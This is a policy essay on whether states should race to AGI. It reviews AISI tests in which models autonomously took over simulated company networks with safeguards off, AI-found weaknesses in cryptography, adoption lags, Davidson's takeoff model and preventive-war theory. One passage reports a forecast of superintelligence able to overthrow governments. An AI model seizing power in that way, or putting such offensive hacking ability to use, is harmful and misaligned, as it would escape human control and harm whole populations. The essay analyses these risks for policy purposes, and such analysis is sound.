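The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one called The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on a second network that included industrial control systems, but a later version of the model completed that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

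AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research systems in every completed run, without human help.

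| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results announced | April 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Hardened | Hardened |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | — | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | — | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer. At the median cost, 1,000 such attacks would come to $168,000, which even a poor country that had the model could afford.

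*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

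AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This is the right test for the racing argument, because a government that controlled a model could remove its safeguards too. The tests' lack of active defenders matters much more. In August, *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reported on two simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA's testers got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly spotted and isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. Active defenders can therefore stop attackers who have already got in, but a state can't count on having good defenders everywhere.

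Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17%. The difficulty ratings are only approximate, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but it improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol in every category below Elite.

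OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI thinks its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. That is a serious capability, but a navy could still fight after losing control of several hardened networks.

### What attackers have done so far

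In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Then on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

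The attackers had combined automated hacking tools, which security testers originally built for defence, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. These tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attacks were also easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

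Criminals and, according to the FBI, state-sponsored groups were using AI agents in real attacks within months of the tools becoming available, which supports Scharre's expectation that cyber adoption will be fast. The NCSC's evidence is weaker on what the best models can do, because most of these attackers were probably using models less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a military that had broken into a rival's air-defence network would try hard to keep the intrusion out of incident reports.

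NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC is more restrained in its annual review, where it expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)).

### From a break-in to a military advantage

If a state wanted to use AI to disable an island's radars for an invasion, its hackers would have to reach the networks that ran the radars, avoid discovery until the day of the invasion, and then shut down enough radars for long enough to matter. The state would also need ships and aircraft ready to attack while the radars were down. AISI's tests cover only part of the work of reaching the networks, because the models started with a connection to the target network.

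Gaining access can be the hardest part, especially if the radars' networks have an air gap, meaning they are physically separated from outside networks. Weisiger thinks an air gap would stop even an AGI. But people carry files and equipment across air gaps, so an attacker could still get in with the help of an agent or a compromised supplier. Recruiting an agent takes time, though, and a better model would speed it up only to a limited extent.

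Cyberattacks have also achieved little in war. Weisiger points out that none has ever generally disabled an enemy's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use whatever capabilities it has. How reassuring this is depends on why past attacks achieved so little. If attackers had too few skilled hackers, cheap AI could make up the shortage, and the record would be a poor guide to future attacks. If defenders restored their systems within days, or attackers couldn't predict what an attack would do, AI would help attackers less. The AISI tests can't distinguish between these explanations because no one was there to restore the network.

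However, even a brief attack could be useful. A state with bombers already in the air could exploit a short failure of the radars without having integrated AI into any of its aircraft. Uses of AI that need little integration may therefore be most dangerous when added to existing forces in the opening hours of a conventional war.

Patching, or repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them, gives attackers less opportunity. AI is speeding up this work too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used around the world, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. A warship's captain who puts off a software update,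 as one did during the fighting with the Houthis, leaves the old flaw in place.

Slow adoption has the opposite effect here from the one the adoption-lag argument describes. The hackers can use a new model almost at once, while the target has to find the flaw and then repair every affected system. Ignoring complications, an attack stays usable for:

target's delay in finding the flaw + target's repair time − attacker's preparation time

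If the attacker finds the flaw four months before the target does and needs one month to prepare, and the target then needs a year to repair everything, the attack works for 15 months. If the repairs took only a month, it would work for four. Bureaucratic slowness therefore makes a military less dangerous to its rivals when it is trying to field AI-controlled drones, but also more vulnerable to attacks that use someone else's AI.

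David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, sees the same imbalance outside the military. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders can't use it as freely and autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can fail dozens of times with little consequence, but an automated defence that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

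### How long a lead in hacking lasts

Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, makes the best case for urgency. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he describes the first mover's advantage in AI-assisted hacking as "significant but perishable". A state that develops this capability first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant backdoors in its opponents' software, to use later or to threaten to use as a deterrent.

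These two uses partly conflict. When an American model finds a flaw in Linux and developers publish a fix, China can install the fix too. If the United States keeps the flaw secret to attack China, American computers stay vulnerable, and China could find the flaw itself. The leading country can avoid this choice only where the two sides use different software, or where it can repair its own military systems privately.

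Recent evidence supports calling such a lead "perishable". In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and AISI later found narrower gaps. It cautions that open models may take longer to match more recent jumps in ability. The consultancy Booz Allen asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of software built around the weaker models then closed the gap. A rival that can't match the best model might therefore get similar results by using its own model better.

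Bureaucracy can delay even hackers. Danzig argues that the Pentagon gives cyber too little weight in budgets and promotions because the United States has no separate cyber force. Pentagon staff waited 203 days for ChatGPT after OpenAI announced it. If a hacking unit had to wait that long for a new model, while Chinese hackers could use theirs at once, an American lead of six months would be gone before the unit could use the model.

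Danzig doesn't use any of this to argue for racing to AGI. He is sceptical of the concept and expects AI to become very good at some tasks well before others. He wants the Pentagon to adopt the AI that already exists, because waiting for AGI would give it an excuse to do nothing. He thinks a state could win or lose the contest in cyberspace before anyone builds AGI.

### Codebreaking

Breaking a rival's encryption might require even less integration than hacking. An intelligence agency that already intercepted messages would need a mathematical discovery that made the encryption breakable and enough computing power to use it. If the agency had stored old messages, it might be able to read those too.

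AI has made this more plausible. On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while the joint announcement reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

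Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it.

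Replacing the old encryption is slow, which helps an attacker just as slow patching does. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Armed forces would probably take longer, because their encryption is built into radios, satellites and weapons as well as office computers. A state that secretly broke its rival's codes could read the rival's messages until the rival finished replacing its encryption.

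The discovery could still fall well short of a military advantage. The rival's armed forces would have to rely on the weak algorithm, and the attacker would have to keep its success secret, because the rival would change its codes if it suspected a breach. The messages might reveal where a fleet was going, but the attacker would need submarines or missiles to sink it.

In response, the NSA asked the companies to pause this research, which fits the racing argument badly. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. A discovery of this kind is easy to steal because it may fit in a few pages, and the thief wouldn't need the model that produced it. A state gains much less from being first if it can't keep the result secret.

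VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. According to a Reuters report from the same day, all three leading American companies had complied, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to review any major codebreaking discovery made with AI. 杨 (2026) retells the report in Chinese in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* ("NSA reportedly plans broad restrictions on AI cryptography research"), and Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries an English version.

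Critics of the pause sound more like advocates of racing. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions wouldn't protect the country, because foreign companies can do the same research and nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. By one estimate in the report, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap were the same in cryptography, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months would have used up about two-thirds of the lead.

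But the same facts weaken the case for racing to gain an advantage. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer at a similar level could too. A 90-day lead is long enough to warn the owners of important systems and start replacing their encryption, but it is probably too short to build a military strategy on secretly reading a rival's messages, unless the rival takes years to notice.

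### Persuasion

A government could use AI to try to persuade a rival's citizens without fielding new weapons. It might be able to influence a chatbot they use every day, but it couldn't make millions of them take part in a debate about whether to surrender.

Even a small shift in opinion could decide a close election or a referendum on an alliance, which might eventually affect military power. But an attacker couldn't rely on this method, because it would need a close vote on a relevant issue to occur when it wanted to act.

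War would probably make the audience harder to persuade. Weisiger accepts that AI propaganda can make people sceptical even of genuine messages, but doubts that any wording could convince soldiers, citizens or leaders to act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspected a message was AGI propaganda might resist the enemy more fiercely. He cites no experiments to support these political judgements.

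### Intelligence analysis

The best public figures on intelligence analysis come from the Maven exercises, in which about 20 people did the work of 2,000. But that reduction in staff came from a platform the military had spent years connecting to its data. The military can give an analyst a chatbot with little integration, but it needs much more to give the chatbot access to every relevant satellite image and intercepted message.

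Better analysis also can't make up for bad information. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s that was supposed to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents partly on how much information they sent in, so agents sent in bogus reports. Scharre adds that AI would be difficult to use for this purpose because there is almost no data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like and no good way to check whether its warnings are accurate.

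AI analysis could shift the balance between nuclear powers only if it revealed something the other side could not easily change after learning of the discovery, such as the patrol areas of all its submarines. No public test comes close. A smaller success could matter in a conventional war, though the side with better intelligence would need forces able to act on it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies predicted the attack and shared their findings with European allies, but Ukraine still had to fight.

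### A narrower case for racing

Of these uses, hacking and codebreaking give the racing argument the most support. Attackers are already adopting AI for hacking within months, and an early lead is more valuable when defenders are slow. If a state stopped improving its AI while its rival continued, its networks could be exposed long before the rival had reorganised any of its forces. In the earlier payoff table, this risk limits how much a long adoption lag can raise the payoff of a state that holds back alone.

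The remaining arguments support staying close to the best in AI-assisted hacking and codebreaking, and repairing one's own systems first. That is a much narrower goal than building AGI as fast as possible. A lead of a few months could help a state disrupt an enemy at the start of a war, but no test shows it producing a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the benefit is also available without AGI, since existing models can break into hardened networks and find weaknesses in cryptography.

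Someone who favours racing could reply that an AGI would be far better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra, and might break into thousands of military systems on the same day. The pace of improvement since April makes this harder to dismiss. But the AGI would also have to get into systems with no outside connection and keep them disabled while defenders worked to restore them, and the state using it would have to win the war before the defenders succeeded.

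AISI could run a more informative test by repeating Zero Energy with a skilled security team defending it, and military exercises could measure how long units take to recover after an AI disables their communications. The case for racing would become much stronger if defenders with similar AI still lost control of their networks for weeks. Recovery within hours would give governments more reason to spend money on defenders than on reaching AGI a few months sooner.

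## Forecasts of whether AGI would speed its own adoption

Most military uses of AGI would need much more integration than hacking does, and armed forces have usually taken years to do that work. The most fundamental objection to reasoning from this history is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. Factory owners took decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, and they had to plan the new layouts themselves. AGI might be able to draw up such plans and do much of the other work of adoption, from testing software to designing production lines. If so, it could be adopted quickly even if every earlier technology was adopted slowly.

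### Two positions on diffusion

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes two positions on how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

People who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, and that commercial and military rivalry would add to the pressure to use them. Others expect slow diffusion because regulation, legal liability, organisational change and a shortage of infrastructure would hold adoption back however capable the AI was. They think the depth of change within organisations is a better measure of diffusion than user numbers, such as the 100 million ChatGPT reached within two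 months of its launch.

Current evidence does little to settle whether AGI would speed its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but even a similar result today would fit both positions, because people who expect rapid diffusion don't claim that current AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Sarma and colleagues think the question may stay open until people can watch far more capable systems run into those obstacles.

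### Which barriers are cognitive

AGI could do some of the work needed to overcome each of the eight barriers Steckler identifies in the US military, but each would still require something that more thinking can't supply.

| Barrier | Work AGI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Design better software, chips and sensors | Making them |
| Cultural inertia | Simulate how a new method would perform | Officers' willingness to give up the old one |
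| Bureaucratic processes | Write requirements, contracts and security paperwork | Officials' decisions to approve them |
| Political obstacles | Draft budgets and laws | Votes in Congress and public consent |
| Industrial challenges | Design weapons and production lines | Factories, machines and raw materials |
| Testing and evaluation | Plan tests, run simulations and find faults | Live trials, and trust in the results |
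| Integration | Write connecting software, manuals and lessons | Fitting equipment and practising with it |
| Oversight | Gather and summarise evidence for commanders | Commanders' responsibility for using force |

AGI would probably speed up integration the most. Much of the difficulty in replacing Claude on classified systems, for example, was the kind of engineering work AGI could do. Training would speed up less, since a drone pilot with a perfect tutor would still need hours of flying.

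Manufacturing may be the hardest to speed up. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage of weapons development. If AGI made thought abundant, the limits would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and data from combat. Lavelle suggests that military innovation could then take weeks instead of decades, but only in a country that had already built the facilities.

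Lavelle illustrates the need for combat data with the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that early versions had poor range and performed badly at altitude, so engineers fitted the Merlin engine. An AGI might have suggested the same change within minutes of reading the reports, but pilots first had to fly the aircraft, and workers still had to build the new engines. Lavelle wants the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons so that factories stay busy and can switch designs quickly.

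Robots could eventually loosen this limit. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Assembling missiles is much harder, and somebody would first have to manufacture the robots.

Organisational barriers would also remain after an AGI had done the cognitive work. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggests that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI. One recommendation is to make more use of mission command, in which senior officers set a goal and let their subordinates decide how to reach it. Senior officers would still have to give up some control, even though an AGI could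 write the new doctrine quickly.

AGI could make the problem of trust worse. If the same system writes the software and tests it, the army has no independent check. Sarma and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when language models wrote most of the prose in their review. The models sometimes cited papers that didn't exist, so every co-author checked every reference. An army would have more reason to insist on human checks, since an error in a targeting system could kill people.

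### What faster adoption would do to a lead

The steps that AGI can't speed up would limit how short the lag could get. Suppose adopting AGI takes a military six years of cognitive work and four years of building, live testing and winning approval, with no overlap between the two. If AGI made the cognitive work ten times faster, the lag would fall from ten years to 4.6. Even if AGI made that work instantaneous, the lag would still be four years.

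If a rival one year behind had the same adoption lag, and AGI shortened that lag by the same amount, the usable lead would still be one year, but the time available for negotiation would fall by more than half.

China could even overtake the United States if the two countries had different weaknesses. Suppose the Chinese military would also need ten years, but with eight years of cognitive work and only two of physical and other work, because China has more factories. Without help from AGI, an American lead of one year would still be one year when both countries finished adoption. If AGI made cognitive work ten times faster on both sides, the United States would field its system after 4.6 years and China after 3.8, including its one-year delay in starting. AGI that removed only the cognitive barriers would therefore favour the country that could do the physical and other work faster.

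This example assumes that both countries' AGIs are equally good. If the American AGI improved itself rapidly in the year before China had one, it might speed up American adoption much more than China's AGI sped up Chinese adoption.

### Davidson's model of automation feeding on itself

Davidson (2023) models that kind of self-improvement in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

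Davidson's best guess is that the more advanced AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms) to train as the less advanced one. With his best-guess inputs, developers would take about 12 years to close that gap through rising human investment alone. AI would shorten this to about five years by automating research on software and chips and by making the economy richer. When he varies the uncertain inputs, the median falls to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

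Much depends on a parameter called ρ (rho), which measures how far extra work on automated tasks can make up for scarce human work on the rest. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on what is left, so output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise it further, up to a ceiling of:

(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess is that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. A more negative value means the remaining human tasks hold everything back more. The last column of the table shows the effect of setting ρ to −2.

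| Share of tasks automated | Minimum output | Ceiling if ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling if ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 8 times |

With three-quarters of tasks automated, changing ρ from −0.5 to −2 lowers the ceiling on output from 64 times the old level to eight times. Davidson describes his evidence for ρ as only weakly relevant.

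His full model also includes machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that an unlimited number of AGIs, without extra equipment, would raise total economic output only about sixfold but speed up computer hardware research about a hundredfold. If weapons production resembled the wider economy, AGI would increase the number of weapons a country could design far more than the number of missiles it could build.

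Davidson's model, which Sarma and colleagues present as support for rapid diffusion, mainly describes how quickly AI's abilities could improve and gives little information about how long adoption takes. Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform only if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year by prioritising them. He also lists lags between developing and deploying AI among the things the model leaves out. Its three-year median is therefore not an estimate of how soon an army could use those abilities.

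AI could therefore improve very quickly inside laboratories while armies and companies changed slowly. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders would then see little of the progress until the developers decided to deploy their systems. A rival government might learn of a window for coordination only after part of it had passed.

### What happened at Anthropic and elsewhere in 2026

The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about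 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders can't fully check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that the team saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

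Anthropic is close to a best case for adoption, since its staff built the tools and can often tell quickly whether an experiment worked. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. If AI research consisted only of writing code, automating 90% of it would make progress at least ten times faster under Davidson's formula. METR's estimate of a doubling suggests that much of AI research is work other than writing code.

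Another Anthropic figure fits the doubling better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that the company estimated Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development. Putting 26% into Davidson's formula, with his best guess for ρ, gives a pace 1.4 to 2.5 times the old one. The comparison is rough, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as automating it.

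Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some releases may have been larger or better, but another likely reason for the gap is that reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build did not speed up as much as writing it.

Military adoption involves a lot of reviewing, testing and deciding, so this result is a reason not to assume that faster coding means faster adoption. But it doesn't show that the gap between the two will last, because much of that work is cognitive, and an AI that could do it as well as people would by definition be closer to AGI than the tools in the study.

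### Where forecasters disagree

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Patel argues that AI research is similar, because a laboratory can run an experiment and measure whether a new method trains a better model.

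An army reorganising around AGI could not quickly measure whether the changes worked. A simulation can suggest that a new kind of brigade will fight better, but a real enemy may behave differently from the simulated one. Patel also doubts that current models could automate white-collar work in general, and grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that their weak ability to learn makes them less productive. Models adopted by an army would need to learn because every headquarters has its own habits, databases and old equipment.

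In a conversation that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better algorithms could produce something like ten years of progress in six months if computing power stayed fixed and data roughly fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

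Some of the most alarming forecasts don't depend on military adoption. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Slow procurement would offer little protection against such a system, but the forecast isn't a reason to race either, because the system could overthrow the government of the country that won.

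In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI research could speed up dramatically while armies kept adopting its results slowly.

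An earlier classification, Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), sorts analysts into three camps, none of which includes that combination. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will gain a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector but not to produce AGI by 2030, and possibly not ever. Skeptics, among whom Webster counts Narayanan and Kapoor, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all.

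Each camp would spend money differently. A sprinter might scrap a new fighter or submarine programme to pay for AGI, which would leave the United States weaker if AGI didn't arrive. A skeptic would spend more on ships and long-range weapons, and would have few ways to recover if AI kept improving. Webster recommends the marathoners' approach because the country can scale it up or down. But these camps combine beliefs about when AGI will arrive with beliefs about how quickly it will spread. Sarma and colleagues separate the two, so their "economic skeptics" can expect AGI soon and still expect its effects to take decades.

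### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Forecasts of adoption are less reliable than forecasts of capability, which are already poor. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend towards earlier AGI dates as robust, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. They give their lowest rating to specific dates and to forecasts of economic impact, partly because nobody has a validated model of how AI spreads. None of the forecasts from Patel, Erdil, Kokotajlo or Christiano estimates how long an army would take to adopt AGI.

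Surveys of AI researchers show how unstable such estimates can be. In 2023 the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but expected full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires deployment, so the difference suggests a lag of 69 years. A year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, a difference of 104 years. The real lag is unlikely to have shrunk by 35 years in one year, and the wording of the questions strongly affects the answers.

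Individual forecasters change their minds quickly too. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, but by November 2026 he again expected superintelligence in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a government can't rebuild its defence industry every time a forecast moves by three years.

These forecasts are good enough to justify preparing for a short adoption lag, as governments prepare for other unlikely but serious dangers. They can't support a policy that works only if the lag is long, such as putting off negotiations on the assumption that there will be decades to hold them. They also don't show that a state should race, since AGI could shorten both sides' lags equally.

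### Signs of a shrinking lag

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. These would be signs that AGI was close, but would not show that armies were adopting it faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities behind such signs are becoming harder to measure.

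Better evidence would be the slow steps getting faster. For example, software releases would rise as fast as coding activity, the Pentagon would approve a new model in weeks instead of months, and engineers would connect it to an old weapon in days instead of months. The strongest evidence would be factories switching from one missile design to another much faster than they do now, because that would mean AI was shortening physical work as well as paperwork.

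Analysts would also have to check why a step had become faster. Even without AI, a frightened government can approve a weapon quickly by skipping tests, as the United States did with the B-29. If AI were shortening the lag, approvals would speed up while tests stayed as demanding and new equipment failed no more often in the field.

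## Evidence that expectations drive arms races

Adoption records and forecasts help estimate how long a military would need to put AGI to use, but governments decide whether to race based on what they expect. A president who believed that AGI would make China unbeatable within months would have reason to race even if the true lag were ten years. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If they are right, a long lag will restrain governments only if their leaders expect it.

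### The commitment problem

Expectations can cause wars as well as races. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains one way this happens. Because war destroys lives and wealth, two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand a better deal, because no higher authority would enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

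Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 in total. It yields 5 a year, and both states value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 10, so war is worth 40 to it. Next year its chance of winning will be only 10%, so war will be worth nothing to it. The declining state therefore attacks, because the rising state can hand over at most this year's yield of 5 now, and it will soon be strong enough to break any promise of more.

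If the same decline instead takes 20 years, at two percentage points a year, a war next year would be worth 38 to the declining state, or about 36 in today's terms. The rising state then has to give up only about 4 this year to make waiting worthwhile. It can offer that much, and smaller offers can keep the peace in later years. If armed forces absorbed AGI this gradually, a trailing state might never face a year in which it would lose nearly everything by waiting.

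A long delay followed by a sudden shift in power would be much more dangerous than a gradual shift. If the balance of power stayed the same for nine years and then shifted all at once, the state that stood to lose power would have no reason to attack at first, but it would attack just before the shift. Slow adoption therefore makes war less likely if power shifts gradually, but may only postpone it if a military spends years preparing and then deploys everything at once.

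In the example, a declining state would accept even the sudden fall if it expected to suffer more than 45 in damage from a war. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which gives nuclear-armed states a strong reason to tolerate a rival's rise.

Fearon's version takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat the shift as the result of a state's choice to invest in weapons. If everyone could see the investment and the shift would be large enough to justify a war, the threat of attack would deter the state from investing. If the shift would be too small to justify a war, nobody would attack over it. War becomes a real risk when the shift would be large and the investment is hard to see. A state may then gamble on arming in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which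 the United States justified by alleging weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

AGI could fit this description well, because governments can't easily see how good a rival's algorithms are or how far its forces have integrated them.

### Attacks to stop a rival's AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies this reasoning to AGI. It examines preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. According to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), the study identifies four variables that affect the risk of such an attack: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, what their state would lose by trying it, and whether they think a clash with the rival is inevitable anyway.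 Leaders may fear a war or extreme demands from a stronger rival.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state that already has AGI knows the technology works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over a forecast. If the monopolist's military were slow to integrate AGI, it would at first have few new weapons to attack with, but it would also have more reason to worry that its rival might catch up before the monopoly had brought any benefit.

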